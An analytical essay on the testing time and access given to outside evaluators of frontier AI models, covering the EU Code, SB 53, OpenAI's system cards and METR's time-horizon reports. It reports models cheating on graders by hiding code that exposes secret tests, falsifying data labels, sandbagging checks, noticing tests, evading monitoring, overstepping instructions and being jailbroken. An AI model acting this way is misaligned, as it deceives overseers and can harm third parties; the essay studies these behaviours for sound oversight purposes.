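The public drafts explain little about the choice of twenty business days. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. The final version, published four months later, introduced the twenty days with the words "for example". The drafters may have presented the number as an example because they had ruled out firm targets, but this is a guess. The final text gives no calculation and cites no study for the number.

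The same figure appears in AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. miclchen quotes it as stating that at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems". This wording is stronger than the Code's, which only calls the period appropriate, but it covers a narrower set of cases. AEF-1 ties the figure to the novelty of the system, while in the Code the time varies with the risk and the novelty of the test method. An old test on a substantially novel model would therefore call for twenty days more clearly under AEF-1 than under the Code.

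The two documents' agreement on this number would be good evidence if their drafters had reached it separately. But both date from 2025, and one group may have taken the number from the other, or both may have taken it from the same conversations.

The Code's minimum of twenty business days is at least plausible. AISI's early estimates for automated tests and manual elicitation add up to two to four weeks, and the Code's minimum is four. But those estimates describe how long AISI's own staff took and don't show what they would have found with more time.

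### Three access levels

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to work out what "appropriate" should mean in practice. They propose three access levels, and a developer would choose one based mainly on how much more capable the new model is.

| Level | Releases it might suit | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Black-box, with written reasoning and a version without refusals | Minimal, but more on safeguards | At least 20 business days |
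| AL2 | Significant jump in capability | Adds further training, word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | More on deployment settings and the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Step-change in capability, when the release decision depends on the results | Adds full access to the model's internals and filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues think the levels correspond to three standards within the Code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and methods beyond it. They also think developers could offer AL2 today.

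The time column hardly changes, since a minor update and a significant jump both get at least four weeks, and the top level gets "more" without a figure. The proposal scales the depth of access with the change in capability, but scales the testing time only slightly. The paper is also inconsistent about AL1, its lowest level. It describes AL1 evaluators as having too little time to re-run tests or design their own, but its table lists twenty business days for them, the same period it describes elsewhere as enough for both.

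According to the paper, evaluators with one to three weeks can find obvious vulnerabilities and get a rough idea of what the model can do, but have little confidence in the results. With more time, they can build tests for the particular model, fix those that fail, and repeat measurements to reduce the effect of chance, which makes them more likely to find a hidden capability. Three weeks is fifteen business days, so the paper places the change from shallow to thorough testing between the fifteenth and twentieth business days. Such a sharp change is hard to believe, and the benefits probably build up gradually, at a rate that depends on the test.

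Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer who can offer only a short evaluation period could partly make up for it with more information or deeper access. They also warn that evaluators in a hurry may be unable to use extra information at all. Both can be true, since a tester with five days can use a one-page note on known faults but wouldn't have time to read a thousand pages of transcripts.

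The evidence is better for access than for time. For access, the paper cites experiments on models with public internals, where attacks using those internals exposed harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting had missed. For time, it relies on published access periods, which were often a week or less, and on evaluators' own accounts of what they couldn't finish. Those accounts deserve weight because the evaluators know which tests they dropped, but the evaluators also have an interest in longer access. The paper cites no experiment in which comparable teams tested the same model for one, four and eight weeks.

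The rest is expert judgement, as the paper acknowledges. It bases its levels on existing literature, discussions with experts and the wording of the Code, and it notes that others may read the Code differently. The paper treats the twenty days in AL1 as best practice, which is a strained reading. The number comes from Appendix 3.4, and the Code defines best practice as what developers generally accept. Developers had generally been giving outsiders much less time than that.

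The AI Office treats the duration of embedded evaluations, the newest kind of testing, as an open question. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the Office invites experts to a workshop on these evaluations and asks what duration and frequency could be appropriate, giving continuous, fixed-term and periodic assessment as examples. It has made more progress on who should do the testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence.

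### Cost, delay and a changing checkpoint

Longer tests take more of the developer's staff time. Staff have to supervise the evaluators, answer their questions and protect the model while outsiders use it, and those who know how may already be busy with the release. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company can appoint one person to coordinate the work, use standard terms such as AEF-1 to shorten negotiations, and borrow safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically.

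These measures would make each day less burdensome, but they don't show that the extra days are worthwhile. The paper argues that the benefits might outweigh the burden, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This is weak support for twenty days, because the same companies usually chose to give outsiders far less time.

Delay is a more serious objection. If a developer releases a model every three months, stopping all other work for four weeks of testing would take up nearly a third of the time between releases. Outsiders can instead start testing an early checkpoint while the developer finishes training and prepares the launch. But Charnock and colleagues concede that the model could change so much during the twenty days that the results no longer describe the version the public gets. The developer could prevent this by freezing the model during testing, but that would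 delay the release.

A reasonable compromise is to spend most of the period building and debugging the tests on a nearly finished checkpoint, then use the last days to rerun them on the final one. The Code allows this because developers can reuse results that are still appropriate. How many days to reserve depends on what changed between the checkpoints. If the final round of training only made the model's answers shorter, a few checks might be enough. If it included thousands of hacking exercises, the earlier hacking results would be nearly worthless, and the evaluators would need much of the period again.

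The objection about delay is also weaker when the stakes are higher. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for months, and a developer that would wait that long for other reasons has few grounds to object to four weeks of testing during that time.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), by contrast, sets no minimum number of days, person-days or tokens for testing. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage serious risks, including those from using models internally. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

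*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach avoids setting a number that might soon be out of date, and the published evidence could help later lawmakers choose a better one.

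The amount of testing then depends on what each company promises. A developer whose framework guarantees outside evaluators twenty business days could be fined for giving them ten. If a competitor promised only "appropriate" testing, a breach would be much harder to prove, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to avoid numbers. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%, and most of the companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions.

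## OpenAI's testing periods since GPT-4: from months to days

No law sets how many days a developer must allow for testing, so the testing periods OpenAI has reported since GPT-4 reflect its own choices.

miclchen's timeline covers the releases from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, mostly by quoting OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes on each model's testing and risks. miclchen compiled the timeline with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it and tells readers to go to the originals. The older rows of the table are therefore less certain than the last two, which come directly from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

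Several of the testers are red teams, which attack a model to find harmful behaviour or ways around its safeguards. SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

| Model and release | Tester | Reported period | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began in August 2022 | Neither access nor working time |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red team | Early March to late June 2024, about 2.5 months of it before release | Access window |
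| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September (12 days) | Access window, up to the end of testing |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September (6 days) | Access window, up to the end of testing |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | Access window |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | Working time |
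| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft AI Red Team | "Several weeks" | Working time |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Prompt-injection red team | Two weeks | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April (8 days) | Working time |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations | More than a month, from 3 June | Working time |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Working time |

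The two figures for o3 and o4-mini may describe the same period, since 15 working days make three calendar weeks. METR evidently thought this was short, as it wrote that it did the work in "only three weeks". Its six days with o1-preview included five weekdays, and OpenAI released the model three days after METR stopped.

None of the figures is a count of person-days. Microsoft's team had more than 70 experts, who tested several checkpoints of GPT-5. If each of them spent five days on it, the total was 350 person-days, as much as a team of ten could do in seven weeks. If each spent an afternoon, it was about 35. (Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen points out, so its red team isn't an independent evaluator.)

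The testing periods did not shrink steadily. METR's time grew over the year to August 2025, from six days for o1-preview and seven for GPT-4.5 to about three weeks for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5. Red teams had about two and a half months before the release of GPT-4o and a little over a month before the general release of GPT-5.6. The fall from months to days appears only if we compare the red-teaming of 2024 with Apollo's three days in 2026, and those were different kinds of work.

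The date of release can also be ambiguous. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 partners approved by the US government, according to *The White House Speed Limiter* (2026), and released it generally on 9 July. The red teams had had 18 weekdays by the first date, just short of the EU Code's twenty business days, and well over twenty by the second. OpenAI said it kept testing the safeguards during the preview. A limited release like this can allow more testing while few people have the model, but the first customers get it before testing is finished.

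### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and other groups who assess the models had recently been given just days for the work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeats the newspaper's comparison of six months for GPT-4 with days for o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

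Eight sources are a good number for a claim about one company, but the comparison between months and days is rough. OpenAI began recruiting experts seven months before it released GPT-4, which is consistent with six months of testing but doesn't establish it. METR had about three weeks to test o3, so not every tester was limited to days, though the eight people may well have described other teams accurately.

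GPT-4 was also the first model for which OpenAI supported independent evaluations before launch. Its testers probably had to spend some of the six months inventing methods that later testers could reuse.

The sources also complained that OpenAI had not tested its newer models after extra training on specialised data. Testers can train a model this way, with help from outside experts, to find out how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but according to the Financial Times it had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini gives such a result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such training, that it follows best practice and that it is open about its methods. This answers the charge that it broke a rule, but it doesn't help anyone estimate what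 o3 could have done after the extra training. A longer test of o3 without that training wouldn't have helped either.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards what the critics wanted. For its most demanding biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, it also used a "helpful-only" version, which is trained not to refuse. On a test of predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, this version scored 0.45 and the ordinary model 0.42, both far below the 0.75 that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. Removing refusals is a smaller step than training a model on pathogen data, but it does rule out refusals as a cause of a false negative.

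A former technical employee also told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test earlier checkpoints instead of the released model. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. This complaint has little to do with shorter testing periods, because OpenAI says it has supported evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. If anything, the problem is more likely with longer tests.

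"Nearly identical" is less reassuring for safeguards, because a small change can determine whether an attack works. Before the release of GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its outside red teams confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration.

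### Whether automation replaced the time

OpenAI's main defence in 2025 was that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. None of the accounts of the Financial Times report includes figures that would let an outsider check this.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one AI chip, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. That equals 1,000 A100s running for about 29 days, and no human team could try as many attacks.

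OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found by having the model attempt hacking tasks. With the safeguards' blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking on, the jailbreak at first succeeded on 10% of the tasks, which fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

Automated testing found something worth fixing, but human testers were still needed, because all those GPU-hours left weaknesses in the safeguards that people could find quickly. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of the same model, often within hours, and expected further work to turn up similar ones. Its testers did have help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, including the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations.

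The computing figures are also hard to compare between releases. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated red-teaming. This figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says that better attackers now achieve more with each hour, so the lower number doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less.

### Shared access and expensive tests in 2026

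In July 2026, the week after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some evaluators were getting far less testing time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article covers frontier developers in general, so OpenAI's share of the problem is unclear, and it doesn't give the number of evaluators who complained. Evaluators have an interest in longer access, but they also have a reason to keep quiet. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this explains both the short testing periods and the limits on access.

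Evaluators often share a single connection to the model, and the developer limits how many tokens it can process. Suppose four teams equally share a connection that handles two million tokens an hour, and one team plans 500 attempts that use a million tokens each. That team can complete 36 attempts in three days and would need about six weeks for all 500. If the developer gave it the whole connection, it could complete 144 attempts in the same three days, without any change to the release date.

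Apollo had three days to test Astra, but only two of them included "high-throughput access" to a version whose written reasoning Apollo could read.

Cost and safety also limit testing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models must exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, he would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy it. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any testing began. One developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper but would mean letting a hacking model probe other people's systems.

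### When a short period is enough

Whether a shorter test is worse depends mainly on how much of the work the testers have done before. The private red teams that tested GPT-5.6 had worked with OpenAI over many launches, and OpenAI says they don't start from scratch with each new model. They already know OpenAI's rules on forbidden content and which attacks used to work. A month with these teams may well cover more than a month with newcomers did in 2024.

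SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 are also more defensible than they look, because it used its existing biology tests. SecureBio finished on 9 April, and OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, leaving two weeks for review, or for more tests if the results had been alarming. OpenAI had also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, which none of the testing periods include.

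The case for a light test is strongest when the new model is no more capable than one that has already been fully assessed. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after Astra, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's appendix on them names no outside evaluator. GPT-6 Sol showed no clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in hacking. Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test in the first tier of biology tests, so OpenAI didn't run the second tier on it. This resembles the EU Code's exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer".

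Automation can also fit many tests into a short time. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra had to label data for research on the welfare of AI models, and it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo ran the task another 20,000 times with instructions that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and found no false labels. All 30,000 runs took at most three days. A hundred runs, the number OpenAI gives for GPT-5.6 Sol, would probably not have revealed the behaviour in Astra.

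Yet Apollo didn't consider the low rate substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. In 41% of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, and 51% at the highest, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo gave this and the short testing period as its reasons for caution. Another 30,000 runs of the same task would have measured the rate of false labels more precisely, but wouldn't have shown how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. To learn that, Apollo would have needed simulations that were more convincing, and those take people time to design.

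### When new risks need new tests

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of models' ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. Part of that score may come from memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra succeeded on at most 31.5% of these. OpenAI could not have finished this work long before it released the model on 3 September, however early it began preparing.

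Other new tests were easier to prepare in advance. OpenAI had begun replacing two of its biology tests before it started testing Astra. When it read the records of one of the old tests, it found that some checkpoints had inferred how many correct answers to expect from the name of a software setting, which contained "single_true". A tester in a hurry could have reused the test without noticing this problem.

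Some tests take a long time to run. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no hints. It first succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they told Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Anyone who had stopped the test after a day would have recorded a failure. A three-day testing period would have been long enough for the full 41 hours of work, but not for repeating it afterwards.

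A tight schedule left AISI too little time to finish studying the results of a new test on Astra before OpenAI published them. AISI wrote the test after other models had attacked real software projects during hacking exercises. In simulations where the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took such actions in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing false identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500. But Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and at the time of publication AISI was still running experiments on whether this explained its behaviour.

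AISI also examined whether Astra could escape monitoring. It found that the model had become much better at solving mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, and at controlling what it does write. AISI did not complete its tests of Astra acting as an agent over many steps, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. The missing tests are better evidence of a loss than the number of days, because they would have shown how the new abilities work in practice.

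A short testing period can also end before anyone finds mistakes in the tests. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original run. Nothing suggests that haste caused the error. It didn't concern a dangerous capability, but the same mistake in a hacking test could have affected the decision to release.

A model can need new tests even when it hasn't changed. On 29 September, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that use Astra and work for users over long periods. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks with changing permissions. When it increased the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs in which the agent overstepped its instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of the violations was severe. But tests that set one task at a time would not have revealed the increase,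 however many days OpenAI had spent on them before releasing Astra.

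## METR's tests of GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's published reports on three of its tests of OpenAI's models show how an evaluator uses the time it gets. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and about two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and it reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In each test, it tried to measure the model's time horizon. The first two measurements were good enough for its purposes, but it endorsed none of the figures it got for Sol.

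### Measuring a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses what a model can do in terms of human work. METR first needs to know how long each test task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow time raises less than it would raise an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking that the task worked.

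The model then attempts the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six separate runs for each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. In each run the model works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions, until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens or time. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

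p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, h was 2 hours 42 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, so b was roughly 0.8. The curve therefore predicts a success rate of about 70% on a one-hour task, just under 30% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a task of fourteen and a half hours. Because the curve has only two parameters, it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), points out that a model's estimated 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because this flattens the whole curve.

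METR calculates the uncertainty by resampling. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing one, so that some tasks appear more than once and others drop out, and then fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Codex-Max the interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and much of that width comes from the choice of tasks. The same choice affects every model tested, so a comparison between two models is more reliable than either figure alone.

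Repeating the same tasks reduces this uncertainty less than one might expect. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If METR had run each task sixty times instead of six, it would have learned much more only about the tasks with mixed results.

METR says a measurement typically takes "at least 1-2 weeks of calendar time", but doesn't convert this into staff hours. Three people working full-time would put in 15 to 30 person-days. The 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day, but METR often has to restart some because the test software broke or a task needed fixing. The rest of the time is spent setting up access, doing elicitation and reviewing suspicious runs.

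### GPT-5: three weeks

METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. According to Lucas Sato, who works at METR, it shared an interim report with OpenAI on Friday 1 August. OpenAI released the model on Thursday 7 August, which left three full working days between the report and the release. The model was probably still changing when METR began, since SecureBio tested versions that OpenAI's system card labels 13 July and 26 July.

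METR estimated that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, had a time horizon of an hour and a half. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a measurement like this, so the three weeks it had left some time to check whether the result could be badly wrong.

The test could still have registered a better model than GPT-5. METR reviewed GPT-5's failures and found at least seven tasks that the model never solved and where METR was confident that the cause was a lack of ability rather than a broken task.

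Another possibility was sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning in some of the tests. METR used a monitor based on another model, o4-mini, to check 789 runs, and the monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR staff also read some of the reasoning and found that it sometimes mentioned being tested, and that GPT-5 sometimes changed its approach to suit the kind of test. GPT-5 correctly named METR and the task in one run but guessed wrong in others.

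METR also asked OpenAI for written assurances on matters that no outsider could test. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. It also said that the results matched what it expected from the amount of computing used in training, and that it knew of no internal tool or technique that drastically improved performance. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models. Sato says METR cut further details of the assurances and some longer extracts of reasoning from the public report, and that none of the cuts affected its conclusions.

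METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage their work, or manage "rogue replication", which means getting and keeping the money and computers it needs to run outside human control. METR said this would probably remain true after further development, as long as the improvement was no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

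METR also pointed out a problem that a longer test before release couldn't have solved. These dangers can arise while a company uses a model internally, or if someone steals it, so if METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would have passed before it got access. It would have needed to start earlier, or to leave enough margin in its conclusions to cover the next model as well. It left the margin, which saved it a lot of work three months later.

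### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: two weeks and a possible bug

According to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received an early checkpoint on Tuesday 4 November 2025. The next day it received a version of it with visible reasoning, but without a guarantee that OpenAI would not retain the data. METR requires that guarantee for its private tasks, which probably explains why it read the model's reasoning only on other tests. METR also sent OpenAI its list of questions for the assurances.

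METR received a second checkpoint on Friday 7 November and answers to the most important questions on Monday the 10th. On the 11th OpenAI told METR to treat Friday's checkpoint as final. On the 12th it told METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on Friday the 14th and published the final one on Wednesday the 19th.

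METR therefore had access for nine working days before it sent the preliminary report. It collected all its results after the warning on the 12th, except where the report clearly refers to the early checkpoint. That left it at most three working days before the preliminary report, and a few more before publication.

METR could rerun the tests that fast because it had already done most of the other work. It already had a set of 170 tasks, most of them with human timings, and it used the same curve-fitting method as before. It had also read failed runs from the early checkpoint to find broken tasks, some of which needed tools the model didn't have or had ambiguous instructions. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the estimate by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's estimate rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

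The model had a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest METR had used. The budget was higher partly because OpenAI's interface made METR's scaffold use more tokens for each action. To measure how much the extra tokens helped, METR recalculated the horizon at lower token limits, counting any run still unfinished at the limit as a failure. It found that the model made productive use of the tokens, but that the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. The 385 runs on METR's longer tasks could have used up to 12.3 billion tokens in total, and a limit of 5 million per attempt would have reduced that maximum to 1.9 billion without changing the result much.

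This is good evidence that METR's budget was large enough for this model on these tasks, but it doesn't show that 5 million will be enough for later models. METR had chosen its earlier limit of 2 million as high enough not to hold a model back, and by 2025 Sato thought that choice might be out of date.

METR also tried other scaffolds, including the one OpenAI built for its coding product, but the model seemed to do worse with them. METR then gave the model two projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game. Staff scored the results by hand. Across the two checkpoints, the model failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had, although one stargazing attempt got noticeably further than GPT-5's.

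### The argument from a small step

METR considered this short evaluation sufficient because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was only a small advance on a model it had already assessed. GPT-5 had lengthened the time horizon by 50% over o3, while Codex-Max lengthened it by a further 18%, well within the margin METR had left in August. METR therefore only had to establish that nothing unusual had happened since then.

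METR also wanted its conclusion to cover six more months of development. It calculated many plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models and many plausible time horizons for Codex-Max, and allowed for OpenAI having had a similarly capable model 60 days earlier. It then took the time horizon that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most reasonable calculations would give a figure below 20 hours, and that models at that level would still not be capable enough to pose the dangers it was considering.

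It had two reasons for thinking so. First, a tenfold speed-up of AI research would need almost complete automation, because reading and correcting a model's code in detail would probably take people more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves. Second, models do better on tests like METR's than in ordinary work. For example, agents that solved hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

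This argument works even if the measurement is imprecise. METR could distinguish a model at about three hours from one at 20 without knowing whether the true figure was two hours or five. The margin is smaller under less favourable assumptions. When METR left out the seven broken tasks and also counted successful cheating as success, the estimate rose to 5 hours 15 minutes and the top of the interval to 17.4 hours. METR still considered this far from concerning, but the upper end is already close to the 20 hours that it expected OpenAI's models to stay below for another six months.

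The argument depends on the trend continuing. METR acknowledged that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing could break the trend, and that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. The later evidence is mixed. Seven months later, METR's standard method put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, below the April projection. But in March 2026, only four months after the Codex-Max report, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That result doesn't refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models, and METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime. But it suggests that Anthropic could reach a pace METR had treated as nearly the worst case for OpenAI.

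METR also admitted to a circularity in its reasoning. It had defined "incremental development" by how much more capable the resulting model was, so claiming that incremental development is safe amounted almost to claiming that a model is safe if it turns out not to be much more capable. METR said it would in future define the step by the inputs to development, such as calendar time or computing. A developer could then decide how much testing a model needs before anyone has tested it, although the same amount of computing can produce a bigger jump in capability if training methods improve.

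The other premise is that OpenAI's assurances were true. For Codex-Max, OpenAI repeated the assurances it had given for GPT-5. It added that it didn't rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model couldn't perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

METR could check some of OpenAI's statements more easily than others. OpenAI said it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and METR could compare that with the benchmark scores OpenAI shared and with its own impressions of the model. METR had no comparable way to check what had happened in training. It could only look for indirect signs in the model's reasoning, and it examined just 81 transcripts, against 789 runs for GPT-5. Its monitor flagged seven as possible sandbagging, and staff judged all seven to be false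 alarms. In an earlier trial on artificial examples, the monitor caught 79% of sandbagging. METR called its evidence on this question weak.

OpenAI told METR that the checkpoint was final, then warned one day later that a bug might have affected it. A developer can therefore give a sincere assurance that is mistaken, because it doesn't fully know the state of its own model. OpenAI deserves credit for the warning, since METR might well not have noticed the problem on its own, but METR still depended on information that only OpenAI had. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

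The argument was reasonable for Codex-Max because several kinds of evidence indicated that the step was small, and a moderately larger one wouldn't have changed the conclusion. But the argument becomes weaker each time an evaluator reuses it. An evaluation of a third small step would rely on the Codex-Max evaluation, which relied on the GPT-5 evaluation, and both relied on unverified assurances. An evaluator can limit this problem by checking each new model against a fixed level that it has judged too low for the dangers in question, such as METR's 20 hours, and by repeating the full assessment after a set amount of total improvement, however small the individual steps were.

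### GPT-5.6 Sol: three estimates from the same runs

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold and updated answers to METR's questions. METR used its newer, larger set of tasks. The obstacle this time was cheating, which METR detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it.

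METR had earlier found 14 clear cases of cheating in Codex-Max's 385 longer runs. It marked them as failures, which cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR's conclusions would have been the same with either figure, but for Sol, how it counted cheating determined the result.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What this assumes about those attempts |
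|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | The model would have succeeded without cheating |

The last column is an interpretation of what each of the three methods assumes, and none of those assumptions is safe. A model may cheat because it is stuck, but it may also cheat on a task it could have solved because cheating is quicker, and counting that attempt as a failure understates what it can do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. So little information was left that the upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work.

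More runs would not have closed the gap between 11 hours and 270, because each would have offered the model the same opportunities to cheat. METR would have had to change the tasks to find out what the model could do without cheating. For each task it cheated on, someone would need to work out how it got the answer, close the loophole, confirm that a person could still solve the task honestly, and run the model again. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR thinks the wording of a task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. This takes days of skilled work, so a longer access window could have been useful if METR had spent it on repairs. Even then, a capable model might find new loopholes, and the repaired tasks would need another round of checking.

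METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. METR had made the same argument about Codex-Max, but this time it had no usable measurement of the new model, so it relied much more on information from the developer.

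METR found the open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught the model cheating and concealing things, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. A later model with a cleaner record would be harder to interpret, because it might be more honest or just better at avoiding detection. METR said a traditional test before release could not show which was true, since that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's work on assessing whole companies is partly a response to this problem.

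### Claude Mythos Preview: too few long tasks

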